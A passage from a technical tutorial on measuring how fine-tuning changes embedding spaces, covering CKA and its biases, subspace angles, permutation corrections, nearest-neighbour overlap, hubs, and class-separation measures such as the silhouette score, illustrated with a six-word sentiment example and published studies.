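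$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle\bar K,\bar L\rangle_F}{\|\bar K\|_F\,\|\bar L\|_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. This is cosine similarity again, applied to two tables of similarities instead of two vectors. With more items than dimensions, an equivalent formula is quicker to compute. It uses the centred vectors $X_c$ and $Y_c$:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|X_c^\top Y_c\|_F^2}{\|X_c^\top X_c\|_F\,\|Y_c^\top Y_c\|_F}$$

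*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) shows that rotation has no effect because, for any rotation $R$, $(XR)(XR)^\top=XRR^\top X^\top=XX^\top$. It also notes that centring removes the effect of a common shift and that the division removes the effect of scale. There are also local versions. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting after fine-tuning, defines one that counts only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models.

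For the six words, the CKA between the two models is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by this measure their representations have almost nothing in common.

### The angle between dominant subspaces

Embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The dominant subspace consists of the $r$ directions in which the centred vectors vary most, and fine-tuning may tilt it. Let the columns of $A$ be these directions in the base model and the columns of $B$ those in the fine-tuned model, all of length 1 and at right angles within each matrix. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest of these is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the ones already used, and so on. The Grassmann distance combines them:

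$$d_{\text{Gr}}(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\theta_i^2},\qquad\theta_i=\arccos\sigma_i$$

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) applies this distance to the layers within a model, setting $r$ to the smallest number of directions that covers 95% of the variance in the final layer. The largest possible distance is $(\pi/2)\sqrt r$, so the result is hard to interpret without $r$. For example, neighbouring layers of the paper's embedding models were about 12 apart on average, which would mean a typical angle of 89° if $r$ were 60, but 34° if $r$ were 400. Dividing the distance by $\sqrt r$ makes values easier to compare.

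In the six-word example with $r=1$, the subspace is the line along which the words spread out most. Fine-tuning turns this line by only 17°, from −22° to −5°. But the line separates the two number words from the other four in the base model, and positive words from negative ones in the fine-tuned model. The Grassmann distance depends only on the line's angle, not on the words' positions along it.

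The choice of $r$ can also determine the result. The line accounts for 92% of the variance in the base model and 98% in the fine-tuned model, so the 95% rule would set $r=2$ for the base model and $r=1$ for the fine-tuned model. If $r=2$ is used for both, each subspace is the entire plane, and the distance is zero regardless of how the words' positions change.

| Measure | Base vs fine-tuned | Same, after a 90° turn of the fine-tuned space | Not affected by |
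| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean drift | 0.79 | 1.04 | whether items moved together or apart |
| Drift after best rotation | 0.79 | 0.79 | rotation and reflection |
| RSA | −0.31 | −0.31 | any change that keeps the order of distances |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | 0.02 | rotation, shift and overall scale |
| Angle between main directions | 17° | 73° | where items lie within the subspace |

### How the scores mislead

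CKA squares the covariances, so a few directions with high variance can outweigh all the others. Suppose an embedding has one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred directions with a variance of 1 each, so that the large direction holds half of the total. If fine-tuning scrambles all hundred small directions and leaves the large one alone, CKA is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+100\times1^2}=0.99$$

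If fine-tuning scrambles only the large direction, CKA is 0.01. Half of the variance has changed in both cases. An unusually long vector, or a small group of texts far from the rest, can create such a large direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA is often easy to manipulate without substantially changing what a model does. Scaling vectors to length 1 limits the influence of single outliers, and recomputing CKA without the top one or two directions shows how much the score depends on them.

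A second problem comes from having too few texts for the width of the vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA between completely unrelated sets of vectors is well above zero and rises with the ratio of $d$ to $n$. The reason is the diagonal of the similarity matrices. Every item is highly similar to itself in both models, and these entries agree even if nothing else does. For random vectors with equal variance in every direction, the expected score works out at roughly

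$$\frac{nc+d}{n+d}$$

where $c$ is the CKA that an unlimited number of texts would give.

| Texts | Numbers per vector | Expected score if $c=0$ | Expected score if $c=0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Someone who compares two 4,096-dimensional models on 500 texts could therefore report a reassuring score of 0.95 after a drastic change. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller than in the table, but still present. When Gröger and colleagues compared pretrained image models on the same 1,024 images, the correction needed rose with the models' width (correlation 0.88). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA for neural networks, reported that CKA approached 1 as networks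 got wider, and this inflation may account for some of that rise.

A comparison set of a few hundred texts per group, which is enough for averages, is therefore too small for raw CKA. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compared image models, most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images, but one that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. An alternative is debiased CKA, as in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Debiasing removes the contribution of the diagonal, but the resulting scores can fall slightly below zero. RSA leaves the diagonal out from the start, and in Gröger and colleagues' simulations its score for unrelated vectors stayed near zero at every width, while Procrustes scores rose with width.

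Searching across layers also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 28-layer models have 784, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. A before-and-after comparison can easily avoid this because each layer has an obvious counterpart in the other model.

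### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any of these similarity scores. It estimates how high the score would be if the two models had nothing to do with each other:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of the fine-tuned model's matrix, so that each text's base vector is paired with some other text's fine-tuned vector, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times. They recommend at least 200.
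3. Put $s$ and the $K$ shuffled scores in ascending order and take the one at position $0.95(K+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201.
4. Rescale what lies above the threshold, so that a perfect score remains 1 and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

5. For a p-value, count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s$, add 1, and divide by $K+1$.

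In the example with 500 texts, 1,024 dimensions and a true value of 0.5, the raw score is 0.84 and the threshold is about 0.67. The corrected score is 0.17/0.33, or about 0.5, which matches the true value. For the six words, the average CKA over all 720 possible pairings is 0.22. The observed CKA of 0.02 is below even this average, so its corrected value is 0.

If the reported score is the best match among many layer pairs, the correction has to repeat that search on shuffled data. Each repeat applies the same shuffle to all layers and finds the best match again. The real best match is then compared with the best matches from the shuffles. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

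The shuffling also assumes that the texts are interchangeable, which is false when they come from several domains. If half the texts are film reviews and half are tax forms, any two competent models will separate them, and that alone can put the score above the threshold. Shuffling only within each domain gives a stricter test, because the shuffled scores then also reflect the difference between domains.

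### Why control runs are the better reference

Even a strict permutation test is easy for a fine-tuned model and its base model to pass. Gröger and colleagues applied theirs to 204 pairs of one image model and one language model, and every pair scored significantly above chance, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. If models trained on different kinds of data pass, a fine-tuned model and its base model will too, unless the training has wrecked the fine-tuned one. A pass therefore confirms that the two models are related, which was already known. Only control runs can show whether the space changed more, or differently, than it would have without the sentiment labels.

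Suppose CKA between the base and fine-tuned models is 0.80 on film reviews. If the runs with shuffled labels score 0.81, most of the change probably has little to do with sentiment. If they score 0.97, the labels matter a lot. If they score 0.70, the comparison is inconclusive, because shuffled runs can move further from the base model than real ones, as noted earlier, and that distance doesn't measure the direction of the change.

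It helps to compare the runs with one another. Five runs with real labels and five with shuffled labels give ten pairs of real runs and 25 mixed pairs. If the real runs resemble each other more than they resemble the shuffled ones, the labels have produced a change that the real runs share, however far each run has moved from the base model. These comparisons use the same texts, width and layers, so the inflation affects them all in much the same way, but it still compresses the differences between scores. With 500 texts and 4,096 dimensions, true values of 0.5 and 0.9 would come out as 0.95 and 0.99, so it's best to correct the scores for width as well, or to use more texts.

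### What whole-space measures have found

The best-known result is from 2020, when Merchant and colleagues compared BERT's layers one by one before and after fine-tuning, using Wikipedia sentences. They repeated BERT's original training three times from scratch and averaged the results, because RSA can pick up quirks of a single model. The upper layers changed most, but how deep the changes went depended on the task. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to its original. After fine-tuning on question answering, the 12-layer model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Fine-tuning on grammatical parsing changed it from layer 4 or 5 onwards.

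Layers near the output may change most because they receive the strongest training signal, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the depth of the changes varied so much between tasks. Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during training to see how many layers needed to change. For the sentence-pair task, performance didn't fall much until all but the last layer or two were frozen, which fits the RSA scores. In an embedding model, the change is therefore probably largest in the layer that supplies the embeddings.

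The same study found the weaker effect on out-of-domain text described in the previous section. The task data came as pairs of texts and the Wikipedia data as single sentences, so the researchers checked whether format explained the difference by repeating the test with single sentences from the task data. They found a similar pattern. Using texts from the training set instead of held-out ones also made little difference, so the effect seems to extend to the whole domain and not just to the texts that the model trained on.

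In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a controlled comparison to study why language models forget old facts when they learn new ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in, and measured drift at the middle layer for entities that appeared only in held-out facts. The invented places had realistic names such as "Bergadena" in one condition and random identifiers, which look nothing like names the model already knows, in another.

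In both conditions, drift rose to about 5% (0.05 in the formula above) during the first pass through the data, which the researchers attributed to the model learning the question format. It stayed there with random identifiers but kept rising to about 11% with realistic names. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier snapshot, kept drift near 5% even with realistic names. So nearly half of the 11% was a general effect of the training, and without the control, all of it might have been mistaken for damage done by the new facts.

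Kaplan and colleagues also measured the average absolute change in cosine similarity between pairs of held-out entities, because drift alone couldn't show whether the entities had moved as a block or relative to one another. The change was about 0.07 under standard training and 0.02 under self-distillation. A rotation would leave these similarities unchanged, so the entities must have moved relative to one another. Oddly, they also moved away from the invented names, and the average similarity between the two groups fell by about 0.09. These results come from one layer of a generative language model, and drift in the final layer of an embedding model could look quite different, but the combination of drift, a control and a pairwise measure is easy to copy.

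Jiang and colleagues argue against merging such measurements into one score. They examined 31 models, 25 of them embedding models, on 30 benchmark tasks. Between consecutive layers, they measured how far the dominant subspace moved and, separately, how many nearest neighbours each text kept. They consider a rotation of the subspace and a reordering of neighbours to be different events, even if both give the same overall similarity score.

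Their pruning experiment supports this. On five models and three tasks, they removed layers without retraining. When they removed 5% of the eligible layers, the lightest setting, scores fell by 2.1% on average if they chose the layers where the subspace moved and bent least, and by 9.5% if they chose the layers that preserved the most neighbours. At 20%, the first rule did worse, with a loss of 21.3% against 15.5%. Averages over 15 combinations of model and task are noisy, but the two rules clearly didn't pick the same layers.

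These comparisons are between layers of one model, but the same argument applies to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Rotating the fine-tuned circle by 90° moves its main direction as far as possible and changes no word's neighbours, whereas fine-tuning moved the main direction by only 17° and gave "good" a new nearest neighbour.

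## Comparing the neighbours of each word or text

A score for the whole space can't show which words or texts changed, and drift can point to the wrong ones, as it did with "good" in the six-word example. Comparing each item's neighbours avoids both problems and measures the change that search engine users are most likely to notice.

### The procedure

1. In each model, compute the cosine similarity between every pair of items in the comparison set.
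2. For each item, list its *k* nearest neighbours in the base model and its *k* nearest neighbours in the fine-tuned model, leaving out the item itself.
3. Score how well the two lists agree.
4. Sort the items by score and read the lists at both ends of the ranking.

The usual score is the Jaccard index, the number of neighbours that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If $B_i$ and $F_i$ are item $i$'s lists in the base and fine-tuned models, and $m_i$ is the number of neighbours they share, then

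$$J_i=\frac{|B_i\cap F_i|}{|B_i\cup F_i|}=\frac{m_i}{2k-m_i}$$

The Embedding Comparator, a tool by Boggust and colleagues, sorts items by their Jaccard index, with *k* set to 50 by default. Other researchers report the neighbourhood overlap, $m_i/k$, which *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (Lin and Smith, 2019) uses to compare sentence-embedding models. The two scores put items in the same order, but an item that keeps half its neighbours has an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33, so it's worth checking which one a paper reports.

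Comparing neighbours requires no alignment, because each similarity is between two vectors from the same model. The two models' vectors can therefore have different numbers of dimensions. Boggust and colleagues compared 300-dimensional emoji vectors, learned from written descriptions, with 1,296-dimensional vectors of pixel values. Drift would be undefined in that case, and also for a model whose fine-tuning added a layer that reduces the number of dimensions.

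*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that, across its collection of models, neighbourhood overlap correlated more strongly with transfer to later tasks than measures of overall geometry, such as CKA, did.

The items at the low end of the ranking are those whose neighbours changed most. The high end is also worth checking, because it may contain items that the training should have changed. If "awful" keeps nearly all its old neighbours after fine-tuning for sentiment, including "great", the training has failed to separate two words with opposite sentiment. The score shows how much a list changed but not which neighbours changed, so it helps to print the neighbours each item kept, lost and gained.

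### Six words, two neighbours each

With *k* = 2, the six-word example gives these lists:

| Word | Nearest two, base | Nearest two, fine-tuned | Shared | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | bad, great | great, seven | great | 1/3 |
| awful | great, bad | bad, three | bad | 1/3 |
| three | seven, awful | bad, awful | awful | 1/3 |
| bad | good, great | three, awful | none | 0 |
| great | awful, bad | good, seven | none | 0 |
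| seven | three, awful | great, good | none | 0 |

The mean score is 0.17. Two random lists of two words, drawn from the five others, match completely with probability 1/10 and share one word with probability 6/10, so their expected score is $0.1\times1+0.6\times\tfrac13=0.30$. The two models agree less than expected by chance, but six words are too few to show a drastic change.

The example of "three" shows a more general weakness, which is that the score ignores how close the neighbours are. In the base model, "awful" was 75° away from "three" and was on its list only because the list had to have two entries. In the fine-tuned model, it is 21° away, and their similarity has risen from 0.26 to 0.93. The score still counts "awful" as a neighbour that "three" kept.

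Chance produces much less overlap in a comparison set of realistic size. Two random lists share $k/(n-1)$ of their entries on average. With 6,000 items and *k* = 50, that is 0.8%, or less than half a neighbour per item. Fewer than one item in 10,000 would share five or more neighbours. Control runs are still a better reference than chance, as they are for the scores for the whole space.

Runs with real and shuffled labels can also be compared item by item. For each item, we average the Jaccard index between its neighbours in the base model and in each shuffled-label run, then subtract the same average for the real-label runs. The items with the largest differences are those whose neighbours changed more with real labels than with shuffled ones. The lists of gained neighbours can be filtered similarly, for example by keeping only those that appear in at least four of five real-label runs and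 in no shuffled-label run.

An item can also get a low score without moving, if other items move around it. In a lookup table, this can happen even to a word that never occurs in the training data.

### How many neighbours to count

A very short list depends on tiny differences in angle. In the fine-tuned model, "bad" is 10° from "three" and 11° from "awful", so with *k* = 1 its only neighbour is "three", and a shift of just over a degree would replace it with "awful". In a very long list, most entries are only loosely related to the item.

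The choice of texts can change the conclusion. *ChEmbed* (2025) describes a general embedding model fine-tuned on 1.7 million pairs of queries and passages to search the chemistry literature. A supplementary analysis compared each passage's neighbours before and after fine-tuning, using 800 passages from chemistry preprints, which resemble the training data, and 800 from encyclopedias.

| Model and list length | Overlap, preprints | Overlap, encyclopedias |
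| --- | --- | --- |
| Original tokeniser, *k* = 10 | 35.4% | 42.7% |
| Original tokeniser, *k* = 50 | 44.0% | 43.9% |
| Added chemistry tokens, *k* = 50 | 49.7% | 46.0% |

With ten neighbours, the preprints' neighbours changed more, as expected. With fifty, the difference disappeared, and in the version with extra chemistry tokens it reversed. Fine-tuning may have mostly reordered preprints within their broader topics, which would change the ten closest passages more than the fifty closest. But each version was trained only once, so the random seed may explain some of these results.

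The right *k* also depends on the size of the groups in the data. Suppose fine-tuning moves the names of all twelve months together, from a neutral region to a place among negative words. With *k* = 10, each month's neighbours are ten of the other eleven months before and after fine-tuning. Any two such lists share at least nine entries, so the Jaccard index is at least 9/11, or 0.82, and the months look almost unchanged. With *k* = 50, each list contains the other eleven months and 39 other words. If all 39 change, the index is 11/89, or 0.12.

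Boggust and colleagues compared word vectors from books of different periods and found that the number of neighbours, *k*, affected which words had high scores. At *k* = 12, these words included "que", which had a small group of French words around it in both models. At *k* = 100, they included names of days and months.

Studies of embedding stability disagree on how many neighbours to compare. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) cites earlier studies in which the number made little difference or a few neighbours were enough, but in its own experiments fastText's neighbour lists became slightly less stable as they grew longer. Wendlandt and colleagues found that longer lists were generally more stable, according to *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2021).

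Computing the scores for several values of *k*, such as 10, 50 and 200, takes little compute, and a finding that appears at only one of them is suspect. If one value has to be the main one, the choice can depend on the application. For a search page that shows ten results, *k* = 10 matches what users will see.

### Near-ties, hubs and duplicates

Tiny differences in similarity can decide which items are among the *k* nearest neighbours. If the tenth neighbour has a similarity of 0.8312 and the eleventh 0.8311, a change in number format could swap them. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how distances lose contrast as the number of dimensions grows, so the scores of competing candidates bunch together. A fixed rule for breaking ties, as in *To Align or Not To Align*, makes the result reproducible but only deals with exact ties. One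 way to measure how fragile a list is is to count the items whose similarity is within, say, 0.005 of the last neighbour's. If there are forty, the membership of the list is close to arbitrary.

High-dimensional spaces also tend to have hubs, items that appear in the neighbour lists of many others. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data, and later studies found them in word and text embeddings. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in image embeddings with *k* = 5. Even in the mildest case, the most frequent 1% of images appeared in over four times as many lists as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in none. Without hubs, the most frequent 1% would have appeared in slightly more than twice as many lists as the average image, and less than 1% of images would have appeared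 in none.

Hubs can distort the overlap in either direction. Suppose five hubs are in every item's list of ten neighbours in both models. Then every item scores at least 5/15, or 0.33, even if all its other neighbours changed. If fine-tuning instead removes the hubs from these lists, every item loses half its neighbours, and the whole comparison set seems to have changed when only five items did.

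To check for this, count how many lists each item appears in. The average is always exactly *k*, so an item that appears in twenty times as many lists is easy to spot. Comparing the counts before and after shows which hubs appeared or vanished. There are also many corrections. One of the better-known ones, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the cosine similarity with

$$2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})-r(\mathbf{u})-r(\mathbf{v})$$

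where $r$ is a vector's average similarity to its own nearest neighbours. An item that is close to everything has a high $r$ and drops down other items' lists. But hubs are not always errors. A review that just reads "Great film, loved it" may deserve to be near hundreds of others. If the application searches by plain cosine similarity, the uncorrected lists are also the ones its users get, so I would report those as well.

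Duplicates left in the comparison set have the same effect as the twelve months. A text with nine near-copies has a score of at least 0.82 at *k* = 10. Training on duplicates can also distort the vectors. Gonen and colleagues removed duplicated tweets after heavily repeated spam made their word vectors behave oddly.

Wendlandt and colleagues found that rare words had less stable neighbours, as expected, but that stability varied enormously among words of medium frequency. Other studies differ on which frequencies are least stable, and the 2021 review found high variance in all frequency groups. A frequency cut-off therefore can't replace checking how much each word's neighbours change between seeds.

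The Jaccard index also ignores the order of the neighbours, so if the nearest and the fiftieth swap places, the score stays at 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a rank-based alternative that compares the positions of the shared neighbours and gives more weight to those near the top. This suits a search engine whose users rarely look past the first few results. For finding changed items, computing the Jaccard index at a small and a large *k* gives much of the same information and is easier to explain.

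### Measures from the study of word meaning

Linguists faced the same problem earlier, when they compared word vectors from different periods or groups of speakers to find words whose meaning had changed. They usually aligned the two spaces with the best rotation, then ranked words by how far their vectors had moved.

Gonen and colleagues proposed counting shared neighbours instead. The fewer neighbours a word has in common between the two collections of text, the higher it ranks as a candidate for change. For a fixed *k* this gives the same order as the Jaccard index. They used 1,000 neighbours, but their vocabularies contained tens to hundreds of thousands of words. In a comparison set of 6,000, lists that long would overlap by 17% by chance.

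They tested the method mainly on tweets, split by traits such as the author's age, sex or occupation. In young authors' tweets, the neighbours of "dam" were words like "damm" and "mannnn", while in older authors' tweets they were "basin", "river" and "reservoir". To measure stability, they trained the word vectors twice on the same text and checked how many of the top-ranked words stayed the same. Counting neighbours gave more stable rankings than alignment on every split, and the advantage became substantial at about 250 neighbours.

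The aligned rankings also contained many names, which Gonen and colleagues attribute partly to groups of words that move together. Their own method is insensitive to such movement because the members of a group remain each other's neighbours. This is an advantage if the movement is an artefact of training two models from scratch. In a fine-tuned model, however, this movement may be a side effect worth finding, as with the months. Measuring drift would reveal it, so there is good reason to compute both measures.

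There is less evidence on accuracy. Two tests compared the neighbour method with alignment on German words for which people had judged the change in meaning, but each used only about 20 words. On the first set, the neighbour method's ranking had a correlation of 0.859 with the human ranking, against 0.800 for alignment. On the second, the correlations were 0.59 for the neighbour method and 0.814 for alignment. Gonen and colleagues describe the output as a list of candidates for a person to check.

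Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, kept the neighbours but measured how their similarities changed. For a word $i$, take every word $j$ on either of its two lists and write down its similarity to $i$ in each model:

$$s_i(j)=\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j),\qquad s'_i(j)=\cos(\mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{y}_j),\qquad j\in B_i\cup F_i$$

The change is the cosine distance between these two lists of similarities, $1-\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}'_i)$. This measure is second-order because it compares similarities instead of vectors. It needs no alignment either. Hamilton and colleagues used 25 neighbours and found consistent results with 10 to 50.

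In the six-word example, the two neighbour lists for "good" contain "bad", "great" and "seven" between them. Its similarities to these words are (0.98, 0.77, −0.50) in the base model and (−0.94, 0.99, 0.94) in the fine-tuned one, a change of 1.29. The change is 0.98 for "awful" and 1.50 for "three", although both have the same Jaccard index as "good". "Three" scores higher because the measure reflects how much closer "awful" has moved to it. "Seven" changes most, at 1.61, so the measure ranks the two number words first. This may be chance, since the example has only six words and is invented.

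The measure can understate changes in crowded spaces. If all the similarities in both models lie between 0.8 and 1, the measured change can't exceed about 0.024, even if the order of the neighbours is completely reversed. Subtracting each model's average vector before computing the similarities usually helps.

Hamilton and colleagues compared their neighbour measure with drift on two centuries of text in English, French and German. Verbs tended to show more change under drift, while nouns always showed relatively more under the neighbour measure. The words "actually", "must" and "promise", whose use shifted gradually, changed more by drift, while "gay", "virus" and "cell", which gained new meanings through social or technological change, changed more by neighbours. It is unclear whether fine-tuning produces a similar division, but the result shows that the two rankings can differ systematically.

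### What film reviews did to "bore" and "7"

The clearest published example of the procedure comes from Boggust and colleagues, who fine-tuned fastText vectors inside an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They trained the network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using three passes over 25,000 examples, and it classified 84.7% of the test reviews correctly. They then compared the vectors before and after training for 4,891 words, which were the 5,000 most common words in the reviews minus those that had no fastText vector.

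| Word | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bore | near "bears" and "carry" | near "dull" and "waste" |
| redeeming | making up for faults | grouped with negative words |
| 2, 3, 4 | among the other numbers | on the negative side |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | among the other numbers | on the positive side |
| 15, 100 | among the other numbers | little changed |
| cinematographer | film industry | little changed |

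The change in "bore" was intended. In a film review the word nearly always expresses boredom, so a sentiment model should put it near "dull". The vector also lost much of its connection with carrying, but that sense matters little for classifying film reviews.

The trainers did not intend to change the neighbours of the numbers. The loss rewards anything that helps predict the label, and reviewers often write phrases like "7 out of 10", so the network learned to treat small numbers as ratings. This probably helps it classify reviews, but the classifier then relies partly on the stated rating instead of the reviewer's other words. If someone reused the vectors to search invoices, "7" would be close to words of praise, which could make the results worse.

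Boggust and colleagues suggest that "redeeming" became negative because reviewers write "no redeeming qualities". If so, the word's vector reflects the "no" in front of it, and would make a review that praised a film's redeeming features seem more negative.

The words that stayed put are also informative, because every word in this comparison was common in the reviews and training could have moved any of them. Boggust and colleagues argue that 15 was stable because it rarely expresses sentiment, and that 100 was stable because it typically expressed sentiment already. The second explanation is doubtful, because all the numbers were close together in the original vectors. 100 may instead have stayed put because few reviewers score films out of 100.

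The study has no runs with other seeds or shuffled labels, so it can't show how many of the low-scoring words changed because of sentiment. The evidence for the seven numbers is still fairly convincing, because if each had moved to a random side, the chance of all seven matching the rating scale would be 1 in 128. The evidence for "redeeming" is much weaker, because it is a single word with an explanation that happens to fit.

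The same researchers also found a limit to sorting by neighbours when they compared two models of chemical molecules. If most items have almost no neighbours in common in the two models, the scores bunch near zero and the most interesting cases don't stand out in the ranking. A larger *k* or the second-order measure may separate them.

### Current models

There seems to be no word-by-word account like this for a recent embedding model. The closest is *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026), which tested eleven embedding models on sentences from film reviews. For each test sentence, it ranked all the others by similarity and scored how consistently those with the same sentiment ranked above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 50. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model scored only 64.3, so a sentence's neighbours in that model were still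 a mix of positive and negative sentences.

Moghadasi then left the model unchanged and trained a small network on top of it, using a contrastive loss and 4,000 labelled sentences, to reduce each vector from 2,560 numbers to 128. The score rose to 90.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across five seeds, so the training clearly caused the increase. But on three other models, the same method lowered scores on a standard test of general sentence similarity by 38 to 41 points. The new neighbours apparently share sentiment but are much less alike in other ways.

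This shows the intended change on a current model but not the side effects. The scores are averages over review sentences, so they don't show which sentences gained odd neighbours or what happened to texts from other domains. It would be easy to run the Embedding Comparator's procedure on the same vectors. For a model that reads context, the comparison set should contain numbers in sentences, such as "a 7 mm screw" and "7 out of 10", because a transformer might learn to treat only the second as a rating.

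Published overlap figures for other tasks are often low. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study in economic history, fine-tuned a BERT model for historical English and reported an overlap of 0.119 at *k* = 5. *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly Supervising on Molecules* found that its chemical model's neighbour lists changed most between the pretrained model and the one fine-tuned on the least data. Further increases in data changed them much less. A short fine-tuning run may therefore change neighbours nearly as much as a long one.

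Low overlap can also reflect a poor starting point. In the economic history study, the base model's vectors were crowded into a few directions, so small differences decided which texts were neighbours. Neruda, Vidnerová and colleagues (2026) had a similar starting point in *Bibliographic Coupling as Weak Supervision for Adapting Scientific Embeddings*. Before they fine-tuned SPECTER2, a model for scientific papers, the average similarity between two papers was 0.91. The team fine-tuned it on 704 publications about artificial consciousness to bring together papers that share at least three references.

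Neruda and colleagues print the five nearest neighbours of two papers before and after fine-tuning. Each paper kept one neighbour out of five, a Jaccard index of 0.11. In the base model, the two papers shared two of their five neighbours, although one is philosophical and the other is about robotics. This looks like an effect of hubs, which are papers that appear in many neighbour lists, and the size of the neighbour graphs supports this. With *k* = 5, the lists contain 3,520 entries. When two papers are in each other's lists, their two entries merge into one link. This left 3,106 links in the base model and 2,740 in the fine-tuned one, so the share of entries that were mutual rose from 24% to 44%. Hubs make neighbour relations one-sided, because a hub appears in more lists than its own list has room to match. Some of the change in the lists was therefore probably due to the loss of hubs,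 which subtracting the average vector might have achieved without any training. Neruda and colleagues point out that they didn't run that control.

The most interesting change is that the robotics paper was among the philosophy paper's five nearest neighbours before fine-tuning but not after. The model may now separate the two fields properly, or training on shared references may have made it miss connections between groups that don't cite each other, which someone exploring a field most wants to find. The lists alone don't show which explanation is right. Neruda and colleagues chose both papers themselves and knew which model had produced which list. For a fair test, they recommend drawing papers at random, showing the lists in random order to raters who don't know the source, and reporting how often the raters agree.

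## Measuring how the labelled classes move apart

Lists of neighbours show which items changed, but not whether the fine-tuning worked. For a sentiment model, we can check this by measuring whether class separation increased. Class separation is the distance between favourable and unfavourable texts relative to the spread within each group.

A contrastive loss should both tighten the classes and move them apart. A classifier head only requires each review to be on the correct side of the decision boundary, so training with one should move the classes far apart in one direction but could leave them as spread out as before in all the others. The measures below differ mainly in whether they include those other directions. All of them require held-out texts with correct labels and the same control runs as before.

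### Distances within and between classes

The simplest check averages the distances $d(i,j)$ over pairs of items, separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels:

$$W=\frac{1}{N_W}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ y_i=y_j}}d(i,j),\qquad B=\frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ y_i\neq y_j}}d(i,j)$$

Here $y_i$ is item $i$'s label, and $N_W$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of pairs of each kind. The ratio $B/W$ is about 1 if the labels are unrelated to the positions, and it grows as the classes separate.

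The six words form six pairs with the same label and nine with different labels. Fine-tuning reduces the mean angle within a class from 79° to 14° and raises the mean angle between classes from 56° to 151°. The ratio of the between-class angle to the within-class angle rises from 0.7 to 11. It starts below 1 because the base model puts opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.

If the classes differ in size, the larger one dominates $W$. With 900 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews, 99% of the same-label pairs are favourable, so it's better to average within each class first.

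Scaling the vectors to length 1 can reverse the result. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (2026) fine-tuned a model that embeds music recordings so that different versions of a song lie close together, and treated each song as a class. On one test set, the ratio rose from 2.78 to 3.23 with the raw vectors but fell from 3.43 to 3.21 with the scaled ones. The lengths had varied more before fine-tuning, which may be why scaling raised the base model's ratio but barely changed the fine-tuned model's. Retrieval also got worse on that test set, so the ratio from the scaled vectors reflected the effect of fine-tuning better there.

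### The silhouette score

Peter Rousseeuw's silhouette score, from 1987, gives each item a score of its own:

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),b(i))}$$

The silhouette score of item $i$ is $\frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i), b(i))}$, where $a(i)$ is the average distance from the item to the other members of its class and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other class. A score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own class than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another class.

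In the base model, "seven" is on average 100° from the other positive words and 62° from the negative ones, so its score is (62 − 100)/100 = −0.38. In the fine-tuned model, the averages are 16° and 140°, and the score is 0.89. The mean score over all six words rises from −0.29 to 0.91.

A common rule of thumb calls a mean silhouette score above 0.7 strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak. But high scores are harder to reach in many dimensions, so the change from the base model matters more than the level. The items with the lowest scores are also worth reading, since in a set of reviews they may be sarcastic or mislabelled.

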